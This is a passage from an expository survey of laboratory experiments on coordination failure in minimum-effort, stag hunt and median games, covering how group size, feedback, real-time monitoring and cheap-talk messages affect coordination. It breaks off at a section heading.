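# How communication, competition between groups and feedback help groups escape coordination failure: the laboratory evidence

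## The coordination problem and how groups fail at it

Coordination failure happens when a group settles on one stable outcome although every member would prefer another. Unlike free riders, the members gain nothing by shirking if the others work, and they all agree which outcome is best. But working hard benefits a member only if the others work hard too, and each has to choose before knowing whether they will.

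Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic example of a coordination problem in 1755: hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, but any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, restates the example as a team whose members share their output equally. The effort of the least hard-working member determines the team's output, so one shirker wastes everyone else's extra effort. Since around 1990, economists have paid people to play small games with this structure. They first tested whether groups fail at these games, and later whether showing people each other's choices, letting them talk, making groups compete or changing who is in the group would prevent the failure.

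### A game with seven stable outcomes

Most of this research uses the minimum-effort game, which some papers call the weak-link game. The version that set the pattern comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each member of a group privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, the "effort". In each round a player earns, in dollars:

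0.60 + 0.20 × (group minimum) − 0.10 × (own effort)

The group minimum is the lowest effort anyone picked, the player's own included. Players saw the payoffs as a table.

| Own effort | Minimum 1 | Minimum 2 | Minimum 3 | Minimum 4 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 6 | Minimum 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | – | – | – | – |
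| 4 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.20 | – |
| 7 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.10 | $1.30 |

Suppose everyone picks an effort of 4 and earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays ten cents more for effort while the minimum stays at 4, and so earns $0.90. A player who drops to 3 saves ten cents on effort but loses twenty because the minimum falls, and so also earns $0.90. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can earn more by changing their choice alone. The same is true when everyone picks any other effort from 1 to 7, so the game has seven such equilibria. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum could save money by coming down to it.

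The seven equilibria are Pareto-ranked, meaning that all players rank them in the same order. A common effort of 1 pays each player $0.70, and each step up adds $0.10, reaching $1.30 at a common effort of 7, the efficient equilibrium. "Payoff dominance" is the principle that players should pick the equilibrium that pays everyone most. A rival principle, "security", is that they should pick the action with the best worst-case payoff. Effort 7 can pay as little as $0.10, while effort 1 pays $0.70 whatever the others do, so effort 1 is the safe action.

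Ordinary game theory is little help in predicting which of the seven equilibria a group will reach. Crawford points out that the usual refinements of equilibrium test whether a player would stick to an outcome that everyone already expects, and all seven pass. These refinements leave out strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what other people will do even when everybody knows the rules and payoffs.

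### How much trust effort 7 requires

Suppose a player thinks the lowest effort among the others will be either 7, with probability p, or 1. Choosing 7 then earns 1.30p + 0.10(1 − p) on average, and choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns more on average only when p is above one half.

A 50% threshold for p is harder to meet in larger groups, because p is the probability that *all* the others choose 7. If each player independently chooses 7 with probability q, then p = qⁿ⁻¹ in a group of n. For p to reach 50%, q has to be 50% in a pair, about 92% in a group of nine and about 95% in a group of sixteen. The payoff table and the seven equilibria are the same in all these cases.

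Real players can also hedge by choosing an intermediate effort. Raising effort by one step costs ten cents and brings in twenty if the others' minimum is at least that high. A player who cares only about average earnings should therefore keep raising their effort as long as the others' minimum has at least an even chance of reaching the next step. Such a player's best effort is the median of what they expect the others' minimum to be. More generally, if each unit of effort costs b and each unit of the minimum brings in a, the chance must be at least b/a.

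### The 1990 experiment

The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, who could not talk to each other. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. After each round, the experimenters announced only the group's lowest choice, except in a few sessions where they revealed every choice. By Crawford's account, a typical two-hour session could pay from $5.74 to $35.30, enough to matter to students at the time.

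Wang's lecture slides *Coordination* (2025) reproduce the choices in each round from Colin Camerer's textbook on behavioural game theory. The subjects started out fairly hopeful, with 33 of the 107 choosing 7 in the first round, 34 choosing 5 and only 2 choosing 1. By the fifth round 37 were choosing 1, and by the tenth 77 were. Eight still chose 7 in the tenth round, earning ten cents each. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), reports that the minimum had been 1 in all seven groups since the fourth round.

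The next treatment makes it hard to believe that the students misunderstood the game. The experimenters cut the cost of effort to zero, so that choosing 7 could never lose money, and 84% of subjects chose 7 at once. By the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort collapsed faster than it had the first time, and within five rounds 84% of the same people had gone to effort 1. Having just seen nearly everyone choose 7 did not keep effort high once misjudging the others could lose them money again.

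Groups slide to the lowest effort even though they would stay where they are if everyone matched the previous round's minimum. Crawford explains this as learning from experience, using a version of the game with two effort levels. Effort 1 always pays 1. Effort 2 pays 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. If members of a large population meet in random pairs, effort 2 is the better choice whenever more than half the population uses it, so if most people start at effort 2, most keep choosing it. If the whole population plays as one group, everyone choosing effort 2 is still an equilibrium, but a single person at effort 1 makes effort 1 the better choice for everyone, and the efficient outcome is lost.

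Weber uses a related model for the game with seven effort levels. Players move part of the way from their own last choice towards the last minimum, with some random error. In a group of fifteen, someone nearly always errs downward. That player's choice becomes the next minimum, and the others then move towards it.

### Group size, effort cost and partners

Later experimenters varied the number of players and found the same pattern. Weber collected the fifth-round minimum from several studies that used variants of the seven-effort game. The last column below adds the break-even confidence for each group size, calculated with the 1990 payoffs.

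| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum 7 | Minimum 2 to 6 | Minimum 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fixed pairs) | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Some of these rows are based on very few groups, but the drop between two players and six is too steep for sampling error to be a plausible explanation.

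People do not seem to anticipate that coordination is harder in larger groups. In the first-round choices that Wang reproduces, the median effort is 4 or 5 at every group size. About 36% of players chose 7 in pairs, 39% in groups of six and 31% in groups of 14 to 16, where the break-even figure is 95%. Wang suggests that subjects may picture one typical opponent and imagine the others as copies of that person. If so, large groups begin with much the same mix of optimists and pessimists as small groups, and their minimum effort is lower because the lowest of fifteen choices tends to be lower than the lowest of two.

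The cost of effort also affects how much effort people choose, although changing it does not change the set of equilibria as long as it stays above zero and below the benefit of a higher minimum. Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, had 60 people in Los Angeles play in groups of four for 15 rounds at a time. Each unit of group minimum was worth 1,000 points, and each unit of effort cost 50, 500, 900, 950 or 990. Average effort over the last five rounds fell from 4.9 at the lowest cost to 1.06 at the highest. The significance tests treat each player as an independent observation, which overstates the precision because the four members of a group react to one another. But the fall is large and agrees with earlier work by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who found that effort drifted up over time at a low cost and usually down at a high one.

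Small size was not enough by itself to produce coordination; it also mattered whether the same players stayed together. At the end of some 1990 sessions, the experimenters split the large group into pairs after its second collapse. Some pairs stayed together (fixed matching) and others changed every round (random matching). In the fixed pairs, 90% of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds. Random pairs never got there. Crawford describes their choices as drifting without a clear trend, while Wang's slides show them falling to 1. Crawford's account is probably more reliable because it summarises the original paper in detail.

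Patience is worthwhile when players keep the same partner. Someone who keeps choosing 7 while the partner chooses 1 gives up sixty cents a round, but earns sixty cents a round more than the safe payoff once the partner also chooses 7. The partner cannot see this patience, because a player who chose 1 and hears that the minimum was 1 learns nothing about the other's choice. But if the partner tries a higher number, the minimum rises with it. Nobody can discover this in a group of fifteen where several people are choosing 1, because the minimum stays at 1 when one player chooses a higher number. When partners change every round, any benefit from a player's patience goes to whoever is paired with the partner next.

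### The stag hunt and the median game

Two other games come up often in this literature. One is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose between a risky action and a safe one. The version that Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross used pays each player 1,000 points if both take the risk. A player who takes the risk alone gets 0, and the safe action pays 800 whatever the other player does. Each point was a lottery ticket for a cash prize.

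Both players choosing risky is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing safe. The risky action has the better average payoff only if the other player is more than 80% likely to take it too, compared with 50% for a pair in the 1990 game. Game theorists compare such equilibria by "risk dominance". In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better choice against a partner who flips a coin. Equivalently, it is the one where a player loses more by switching alone. A player who switches alone loses 200 points at the risky equilibrium and 800 at the safe one, so the safe equilibrium is risk dominant. In the 1990 game with two players, efforts 7 and 1 tie on this test, because a player who switches alone from either one to the other loses sixty cents.

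Cooper and colleagues gave people a new partner each time. Without communication, both players took the safe action in 160 of the last 165 plays that Wang tabulates, and no pair reached the efficient outcome. The finding that pairs coordinate easily therefore applies to particular payoffs and lasting partners. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), who dispute that failure is the normal result, single out changing partners in their survey *When and Why?* as a feature that lowers efficiency in the stag hunt studies.

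The median game changes which member of the group matters. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, used it to compare the pull of payoff dominance, security and precedent, meaning an earlier outcome that shapes what players expect next. In the main version nine players again pick efforts from 1 to 7, and each earns:

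0.70 + 0.10 × (median − 1) − 0.05 × (median − own effort)²

Any effort level is again an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and 7 is again the best, paying $1.30. The safe action is now 3, which always pays at least $0.50. One cautious player can no longer ruin the outcome for everyone, because a single low choice out of nine barely moves the median, if at all.

Choices in this game settled at each group's first-round median, neither collapsing nor climbing, and by the tenth round 53 of 54 subjects were choosing 4 or 5. Two variants in Wang's slides help explain the opening choices. In one, any choice off the median paid nothing, so security gave no guidance, and 52% opened with 7. In the other, a higher median brought no extra money, so payoff dominance gave no guidance, and 41% opened with the safest number. The two principles conflicted in the main version, and most people opened with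 a number somewhere in between.

Devetag and Ortmann point out that the median game differs from the minimum-effort game in its penalties as well as in its use of the median. Straying from the group costs a steady ten cents per step in one game, while in the other the penalty grows with the square of the distance and can push earnings below zero. Either difference could affect how people play, so the switch from minimum to median may not explain the whole contrast between the games.

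### Minimums, earnings and recovery

Devetag and Ortmann note that "coordination failure" has two meanings in these papers. Some authors mean that a group reaches no equilibrium. More commonly, and here, the term means that a group settles on an equilibrium worse than the efficient one. The two problems cost money in different ways, and a remedy can ease one while making the other worse.

Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, ran the 1990 payoff table in pence with 297 people in Birmingham, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of three or six. Group size had a large effect, while gender had no significant effect. In the mixed-gender groups of three, the average minimum was 4.88 and players earned about 103 pence a round. In the mixed groups of six, the average minimum was 2.3 and players earned 70.27 pence a round, barely more than the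 70 they would have earned if everyone had chosen 1 from the start. Their average effort was 3.57, and the cost of effort above the minimum, which earned them nothing, cancelled almost the entire gain from the higher minimum.

The same arithmetic explains an odd result in Myung and Romero's data. Average earnings mostly fell as effort became more expensive, but at very high costs they could rise again. Groups facing those costs quickly dropped to the lowest effort level and stayed there, so they wasted less effort. A treatment that raises the minimum effort therefore doesn't necessarily make anyone better off, and one that raises average effort may make people poorer.

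Timing matters as much. Reversing failure in a group whose members have already seen the minimum stay at 1 is harder than getting a new group to start high and stay there. The large groups of 1990 never raised their minimum again under the original payoffs, as Weber notes. More time does not reliably help either. In 1998 Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart reported that five of six groups became efficient over 90 rounds, against one of six over ten. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested the idea on 78 groups of four in Copenhagen. Three of 38 groups reached the efficient outcome in ten rounds and four of 40 in fifty, and multiplying the stakes per round by five made no difference. Their groups were smaller, which should have helped, but they deliberately made the game harder by setting the cost of effort at two thirds of the gain from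 a higher minimum. Even so, with 78 groups against 18, theirs is the better evidence on whether more time alone works.

Gärtner and colleagues also saw effort jump whenever they reshuffled the groups or announced ten more rounds, then fall back within a few rounds. Any interruption can produce a temporary rise like this, so researchers studying recovery need to follow groups well past the first round after an intervention, and preferably compare them with groups that had only an interruption.

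A member of a failed group who moves alone from 1 to 7 cuts their own pay from $0.70 to $0.10, and the minimum stays at 1. If the experimenter announces only the minimum, the other members never find out that anyone tried to raise it.

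## Showing people what everyone chose

An obvious remedy is to announce every member's choice after each round. With this full feedback, a player who tries a high effort alone still loses money, but the others can see that somebody tried. With limited feedback, they learn only the lowest effort in the group. The payoffs and equilibria are the same either way, so standard theory gives no reason to expect the announcement to matter. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested whether full feedback makes a difference in groups that have already failed to coordinate.

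### The turnaround game

Their "turnaround game" is a minimum-effort game presented as a firm. Four employees stay together for thirty rounds. In each round they decide how many hours of a 40-hour week to spend on "Activity A", choosing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The instructions avoid the word "effort", but that is what the hours stand for. Each employee earns, in experimental pesetas worth a fifth of a cent:

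200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm)

B is a bonus rate that the experimenters control. Raising it makes coordination more rewarding without removing any equilibrium. At both rates they used, 6 and 10, everyone choosing 0 is stable, and so is everyone choosing 40.

Suppose all four employees have been choosing 0, and one of them considers going up to 10.

| | B = 6 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
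| Stay at 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Go to 10, and someone else stays at 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Go to 10, and all three others do too | 210 | 250 |
| Chance that all three follow needed to break even | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Chance needed for each one, if they decide independently | 94% | 79% |

If P is the chance that all three colleagues go up, an employee who goes up earns 150(1 − P) + 210P on average at B = 6. This exceeds the safe 200 only when P is above 5/6. If the colleagues choose independently and are equally likely to go up, each must do so with a probability above about 94% (the cube root of 5/6), and the employee gains only ten pesetas, or two cents, if they all do. At B = 10, the 210 becomes 250 and the threshold for P falls to one half.

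The thirty rounds came in three blocks of ten. At the start of each block, employees learned its bonus rate but not the later rates. Some firms had the sequence 6/10/10, which lets a firm fail and then gives it a reason to recover. Others had 10/10/6, which lets a firm succeed and then weakens the incentive. Within each sequence, some firms got full feedback and the rest got limited feedback. Each of the four treatments had ten firms, except 6/10/10 with full feedback, which had nine. The employees were students in Barcelona and Cleveland.

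### Recovery, decline and history

During the first ten rounds, at B = 6, feedback made no visible difference. When the bonus went up in round 11, many employees in both conditions raised their effort at once, and the average minimum rose by similar amounts. In round 12, individual effort began to fall under limited feedback and the minimum stopped rising, while under full feedback the minimum kept rising. It rose again in round 21, after a pause in which the experimenters announced only that the bonus had not changed.

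Brandts and Cooper measured the gap with an ordered probit regression, which treats a firm's minimum as determined by an underlying continuous score, measured in standard deviations of its random variation. With limited feedback, the higher bonus raised the score by 0.57 in rounds 11 to 15. Full feedback added 0.71 to that rise, a further 0.69 in rounds 16 to 20 and another 0.43 in rounds 21 to 25. In a more cautious version of the regression, the first of these three additions is significant only at the 10% level, while the later two remain significant. The evidence is therefore strongest for a recovery that builds over many rounds.

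They had also expected full feedback to protect successful firms when the bonus fell, because employees could see that some colleagues were keeping up their effort. But it had no detectable effect on how firms responded to the cut (estimate −0.07, standard error 0.19). This was a weak test of the idea, because hardly anyone responded to the cut by working less. With limited feedback, individual effort even jumped in round 21, when the bonus fell. The jump soon faded, and it looks like the temporary rise that Gärtner and colleagues saw in Copenhagen after an interruption.

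Among firms that started at B = 10, those with full feedback did better from the first rounds, by about one standard deviation, because their effort held steady while effort in the others decayed. Brandts (2009) summarizes the experiment in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, writing that limited feedback has little effect on whether failure emerges. That fits the firms that started at B = 6, but not the ones that started at B = 10. Perhaps so few people were trying at the lower bonus that seeing their effort encouraged no one.

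Full feedback also made firms more dependent on their history, which Brandts and Cooper had not expected. Under full feedback, firms that came to B = 10 after ten poor rounds at B = 6 did better than firms that had started at B = 10, by about 0.7 after the first ten rounds at that bonus. Under limited feedback, the firms that had started at B = 10 did better, but by a smaller margin. At B = 6, firms that had first spent twenty rounds at the higher bonus scored above firms that had started at B = 6, by about 1.5 with full feedback and 0.7 to 0.8 with limited feedback.

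Oddly, an early failure can leave a firm better off than a decent start. Brandts and Cooper attribute this to the unusually strong burst of attempts that a raise prompts after a bad spell. Such attempts tend to succeed under full feedback, so firms whose history has prompted more of them do better. Under limited feedback most attempts fail, so their number matters less.

### Leaders and laggards

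To see why the attempts fail, Brandts and Cooper sorted employees by what they had done in the previous round. "Leaders" had chosen more than the firm's minimum, and "laggards" had chosen exactly the minimum. For a firm to recover, several leaders must move up together and bear losses until the laggards follow. An employee who goes straight to 40 while one colleague stays at 0, for example, earns nothing in that round.

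Full feedback could help because laggards see an example to follow, or because leaders see that they are not alone. The data fit the second explanation better. Leaders tended to cut their effort sharply in both conditions, but in the 6/10/10 firms the average cut was 75% larger with limited feedback. Laggards raised their effort slightly, by about the same amount in both conditions. A leader may think it worth waiting for one holdout, but if she learns only that the minimum is still 0, she cannot tell whether one colleague is holding out or all three are.

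The comparison may understate the effect on laggards. By this definition, everyone in a firm where all four choose 40 is a laggard, and none of them can go higher. Full feedback produced more such firms, which would pull the laggards' average change towards zero. Brandts later put more weight on the followers, arguing that leading by example breaks down under limited feedback because laggards cannot see the leader's choice. When he and Cooper then studied managers' messages, they used limited feedback so that the manager would be the main source of leadership. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, also concluded that failure persists because of followers, some of whom do not follow the leader. They had followers state how they would respond to each choice a leader might make.

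The number of leaders matters too. Brandts describes a related set of turnaround experiments, all with full feedback, in which the bonus rose from 6 to 8, 10 or 14 in round 11. For the 38 firms where the minimum had been 0 just before the rise, he counted each firm's "strong responders", the employees who immediately raised their effort by at least 20 hours.

| Strong responders in round 11 | Firms | Average minimum in round 20 |
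|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 30.0 |

The firm's minimum in round 11 did not predict its minimum in round 20 in this way, yet employees with limited feedback see only the minimum. Limited feedback therefore hides the choices that, early on, help predict whether a firm will recover.

A bigger raise did not produce a better recovery. The firms with the highest bonus, 14, had the lowest minimums in rounds 16 to 20. The raise seems to work mostly as a shared cue to try again, and the result depends on how many people do so and how long they persist.

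The game-theoretic models that Brandts and Cooper tried on their earlier full-feedback data failed to reproduce this pattern. One of them, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that people make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes would reduce their earnings more. It ignores past rounds, so it was unlikely to match a group that changes over time. A more plausible candidate was experience-weighted attraction, a learning model in which each effort level has a score based on what it earned, or would have earned, in past rounds, and players favour the levels with high scores. In simulations with this model, laggards did not raise their effort, which led the leaders to lower theirs, whereas real laggards tended to follow when others made big increases.

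An example suggests why. Suppose two employees choose 0 and two choose 40. Either of the two at 0 would have earned less by choosing more, since the other's 0 would still have set the minimum. If they learned only from payoffs, they would have no reason to choose more. But people can also see that two colleagues chose 40 and guess what the group might choose next.

### Why other experiments disagree

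Full feedback has not always helped in other studies. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2011) identify four earlier studies in which players saw everyone's choices after the round. Brandts and Cooper found less coordination failure, as did Berninghaus and Ehrhart in 2001. Giovanna Devetag found outcomes as inefficient as without the information in a 2005 experiment on whether precedents carry over from one game to another, as did van Huyck and colleagues in the 1990 sessions where they revealed every choice.

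Devetag and Ortmann favour group size as the explanation, finding that on balance full feedback seems to help in small groups. A comparison of the payoffs makes this more plausible. The break-even chance in the 1990 game was one half, the same as in the turnaround game at B = 10, so the incentive to try was no weaker. But to reach that chance, a person must be 79% confident in each of three colleagues, or 95% confident in each of fifteen. Full feedback also shows how many people are holding the group back. In a firm of four, someone who chooses 40 and sees two colleagues do the same knows that only one person is left to persuade, while in a group of sixteen there would be thirteen.

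The results of Deck and Nikiforakis's control condition fall in between. Their groups of six saw all the members' choices after each round. Five of the ten groups rose to effort 7, and four ended at or near effort 1. In the data Weber collected, none of the ten groups of six had a minimum of 7 in the fifth round. But Deck and Nikiforakis paid more for a higher minimum, which lowered the break-even chance to 40%, and they had no condition with limited feedback. An experiment that varied both group size and feedback would give better evidence than these comparisons across laboratories.

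A fresh cue to try probably makes feedback more useful, but it can't account for the whole difference. In the turnaround game, a raise gave everyone in the failed firms such a cue at the same moment, while the large groups of 1990 had none when their effort was first collapsing. But the firms that started at B = 10 benefited from full feedback in their first rounds, before they had any history to overcome.

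### Watching effort in real time

Feedback after a round comes too late to keep a leader from losing money in that round, so Deck and Nikiforakis let people watch one another while they were still choosing. Their 180 students at Chapman University in California played ten rounds in fixed groups of six. The payoffs were those of the 1990 game, except that each unit of the minimum was worth 25 cents instead of 20. Everyone's effort started each round at 1, and for 60 seconds they could change it as often as they liked. Only the effort at the final second counted for pay.

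One set of groups saw no one else's effort until the round was over. A second set saw the current effort of all six members throughout the round. In a third, players were arranged in a circle and saw only the current effort of the two people next to them. Everyone learned all the final choices after each round, so the groups differed only in what they saw during the round.

| | No live view | Two neighbours live | Everyone live |
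|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached effort 7 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average minimum, all rounds | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Average minimum, last five rounds | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Group effort above the minimum, units per round | 8.1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Average earnings over ten rounds | $8.59 | $10.00 | $12.37 |

Perfect coordination would have paid $16.50, and everyone choosing 1 throughout would have paid $7.50. Groups without a live view earned only about a dollar more than $7.50, even though half of them eventually reached the highest level. A live view of everyone's choices increased earnings both by raising the minimum and by reducing wasted effort.

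In one group whose members could see everyone's choices, five members were at 7 within 11 seconds of the start. The sixth stayed at 1, and by the twentieth second many of the others had begun to come back down. The same thing happened in rounds two and three. In round four the sixth member went up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group chose 7 in every round from then on. Under ordinary full feedback, each failed attempt would have cost the other five members 60 cents apiece, but here they could see that high effort was not working and lower their choices before they paid for it.

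Group size and after-round feedback were the same in all three conditions, so timing itself makes a difference. But Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017), in *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, tested a similar idea and found a weaker effect. They compared continuous play, in which people could change effort freely for 60 seconds, with ordinary rounds, and showed players either everyone's effort or only the minimum. Continuous play by itself did not significantly improve coordination. Showing everyone's effort raised average effort in continuous play but not in ordinary rounds, another case in which after-round feedback did not help. In continuous play, the minimum was also substantially higher when players saw everyone's effort, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every condition some groups reached 7 and others stayed at 1, so a moderate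 benefit would have been hard to detect.

Players in continuous time rarely managed to raise their effort together when they could see only the minimum. That agrees with Brandts and Cooper's account of leaders who cannot find one another. The cost of signalling may explain part of the difference in results between the two real-time studies. Deck and Nikiforakis's players could signal for free until the last moment. Leng and colleagues wanted to rule out free signals, and even left out unpaid practice rounds because players could have used them to advertise high effort.

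### Seeing only the neighbours

In Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment, the average minimum in the circle was not significantly higher than with no live view. They had expected information to travel around the circle, because a player who saw a neighbour at 7 could infer that the neighbour's other neighbour was probably at 7 too. With ten groups per condition, the circle may still have a modest benefit. Groups in the circle wasted less effort, but fewer of them reached the top.

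Coordination often failed because of a panic in the last seconds. In one round, all six members of a circle had reached high effort when, with three seconds left, one of them lowered theirs. The two neighbours followed, then the neighbours' neighbours, and before time ran out four of the six had gone from 7 to 1. A fifth was still lowering their effort, and the sixth, who sat farthest from the first, had no time to respond. In the second half of the experiment, eight of the ten circle groups had at least one member who cut their effort at the last moment even though everyone they could see had settled on the same effort above 1. That happened in only two of the ten groups where everyone could see everyone.

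Deck and Nikiforakis attribute these panics to doubt about what a neighbour's choice means. A neighbour at 7 may be matching high effort farther round the circle, or may be trying to coax somebody still at 1 to choose a higher number. Past failures make the second explanation more likely. Seeing everyone's choices removes this doubt, but not every risk. Two of the groups with a full view never settled at 7, apparently because one person in each kept lowering their effort just before the end.

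Groups can fail to coordinate when members see only some of the others' choices, even if nobody has a safe action to fall back on. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) put students into networks of 10, 15 or 20 and asked them to agree on red or blue, one of which was correct. At the start of each round, 60% of the players received a private hint pointing to the correct colour and 40% received one pointing to the wrong colour. They then had 60 to 90 seconds to choose and change colours, seeing only their direct neighbours' choices. If everyone was on the correct colour at the same moment, the round ended and each player earned 50 cents. Otherwise nobody earned anything. Groups failed here by not agreeing unanimously on the correct colour, which is a different problem from settling on low effort.

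Undergraduates at the University of Southern California succeeded in 82% of rounds in networks of ten and 70% in networks of fifteen. Students at a Los Angeles high school succeeded in 26% and 21%. The undergraduates changed colour more often, and were much less likely to keep their colour once the whole network had agreed on the wrong one. The two groups differ in age, schooling and background, so we cannot attribute the gap to any one of these.

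A poor arrangement of information lowered success most in the largest networks. Among undergraduates in networks of twenty, the success rate was 45% when players had more neighbours and the wrong hints were spread evenly, but 5% when they had fewer neighbours and the wrong hints were clustered. In networks of ten, the same change lowered success from 88% to 63%. For the undergraduates, clustering accounted for most of the drop, and the number of neighbours had no significant effect of its own.

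Brocas and Carrillo give an example of how a network can get stuck. Ten players choose red and ten choose blue, with each colour filling two neighbouring clusters. Sixteen players then see three neighbours who all chose the same colour as they did, and each of the other four sees only one neighbour who chose differently, so nearly everyone has good reason to think the problem lies somewhere else.

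## One-way and two-way messages between two players

A player can send a message before anyone takes a risk, whereas full feedback shows only past choices and so can't encourage players until someone has taken one. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing and aren't binding, so a player can announce one action and then take another. Theorists disagree about whether cheap talk should help people coordinate, and experimenters have mostly tested it on pairs playing the stag hunt.

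### The 1992 experiment

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, added messages to their stag hunt, where players choose between a safe 800 points and a risky 1,000. People played 22 rounds with changing partners. In one treatment, nobody could send a message. In another, one member of each pair announced their intended action, and in a third, both did so at the same time. Everyone then chose an action, and players did not have to do what they had announced.

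Surveys usually report that pairs reached the efficient outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. These figures cover only the last 11 rounds. Charness obtained the complete data and gives some results for the first 11 rounds in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). In those rounds, pairs reached the efficient outcome 10% of the time without messages and 65% with one-way messages. One-way messages therefore helped a great deal, but pairs using them reached the efficient outcome less often as players gained experience.

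Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, attributes the advantage of two-way messages to reassurance. A player who receives the message "I intend to take the risky action" has some reason to expect the sender to take it. When only one player can send a message, the sender gets no reply and has to guess whether the receiver was convinced.

In the first 11 rounds, a lone sender had little reassurance. Receivers who got a message promising to take the risk took it themselves 82% of the time, barely above the 80% needed for the sender to break even. A sender who kept the promise could therefore expect about 820 points, against a certain 800 for playing safe. After meeting one or two sceptical receivers, a sender could easily conclude that the risk wasn't worth taking. When both players send messages, each receives a promise as well as making one. Later experimenters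 extended this to groups of nine, where each player needs reassurance from eight others.

One-way messages work better than two-way messages in some games. In "Battle of the Sexes", two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. Crawford reports that they coordinated about 95% of the time when one player could announce an intention, but only 55% when both announced at once. One announcement is enough to settle whose favourite they will play, and a second can contradict it. Cooper and colleagues also tested coordination games with an added "cooperative" strategy. In these games, one-way messages increased efficient play, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failure.

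### Why a promise might carry no information

Adding messages to a game does not remove any of its equilibria. If receivers ignore every message, senders have no reason to choose their messages carefully, and if senders choose messages at random, receivers are right to ignore them. Theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium. Under standard theory, messages can therefore help players coordinate, but the theory does not predict that they will.

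Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that when players share a language, announcing an equilibrium can make it focal, meaning that it stands out as the one to expect. If one player proposes an equilibrium and the other believes the proposal, neither can gain by departing from it. In the stag hunt, the message "I intend to take the risky action" is self-committing, because a sender who expects to be believed does best by taking that action.

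Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this does not give the receiver a reason to believe the message. A receiver should also ask what the sender would have said if they were planning to play safe. The answer depends on what the safe action pays. The three games used in the experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) illustrate this. In all three, the risky action pays 1,000 if both players take it and 0 otherwise.

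| | 800/800 game | 700/900 game | 900/700 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action pays, if the other plays safe | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Safe action pays, if the other takes the risk | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Chance that the other takes the risk needed to break even | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |

In the 700/900 game, a sender who has decided to play safe earns 900 if the receiver takes the risk and 700 if the receiver plays safe. This sender therefore has an incentive to announce the risky action, hoping that the receiver will believe it and take the risk. A sender who intends to take the risk makes the same announcement, so the receiver cannot use it to tell which kind of sender they face.

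A message is self-signalling if the sender wants it believed only when it is true. The risky announcement in the 700/900 game is self-committing but not self-signalling. In the 900/700 game it is both, because a sender who plans to play safe earns 200 points more if the receiver plays safe too. The 800/800 game, which Cooper and colleagues used, is a borderline case, because a sender who plans to play safe gets 800 whatever the receiver does and so has no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

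Farrell thought the order of decisions might matter. He found Aumann's argument compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say. If they speak first, a sender who expects to be believed earns 1,000 by keeping the promise and 900 by breaking it, even in the 700/900 game. Aumann's argument also relies on messages being free, and other experimenters have charged for them.

Ellingsen and Östling offer a different reason why people might believe messages in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* They use a "level-k" model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players, who may exist only in other players' minds, pick an action at random and announce it truthfully. Level-1 players think they face a level-0 player, so they believe what they hear. Level-2 players think they face a level-1 player, so they announce the risky action, expect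 to be believed, and choose that action.

This model can also explain why two-way messages do better in the stag hunt. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose at random whatever the message, and so plays safe. If the sender also receives a message promising to take the risk, they take it too. The explanation assumes that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. Without this assumption, messages have no effect in the model.

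### Manchester and Barcelona

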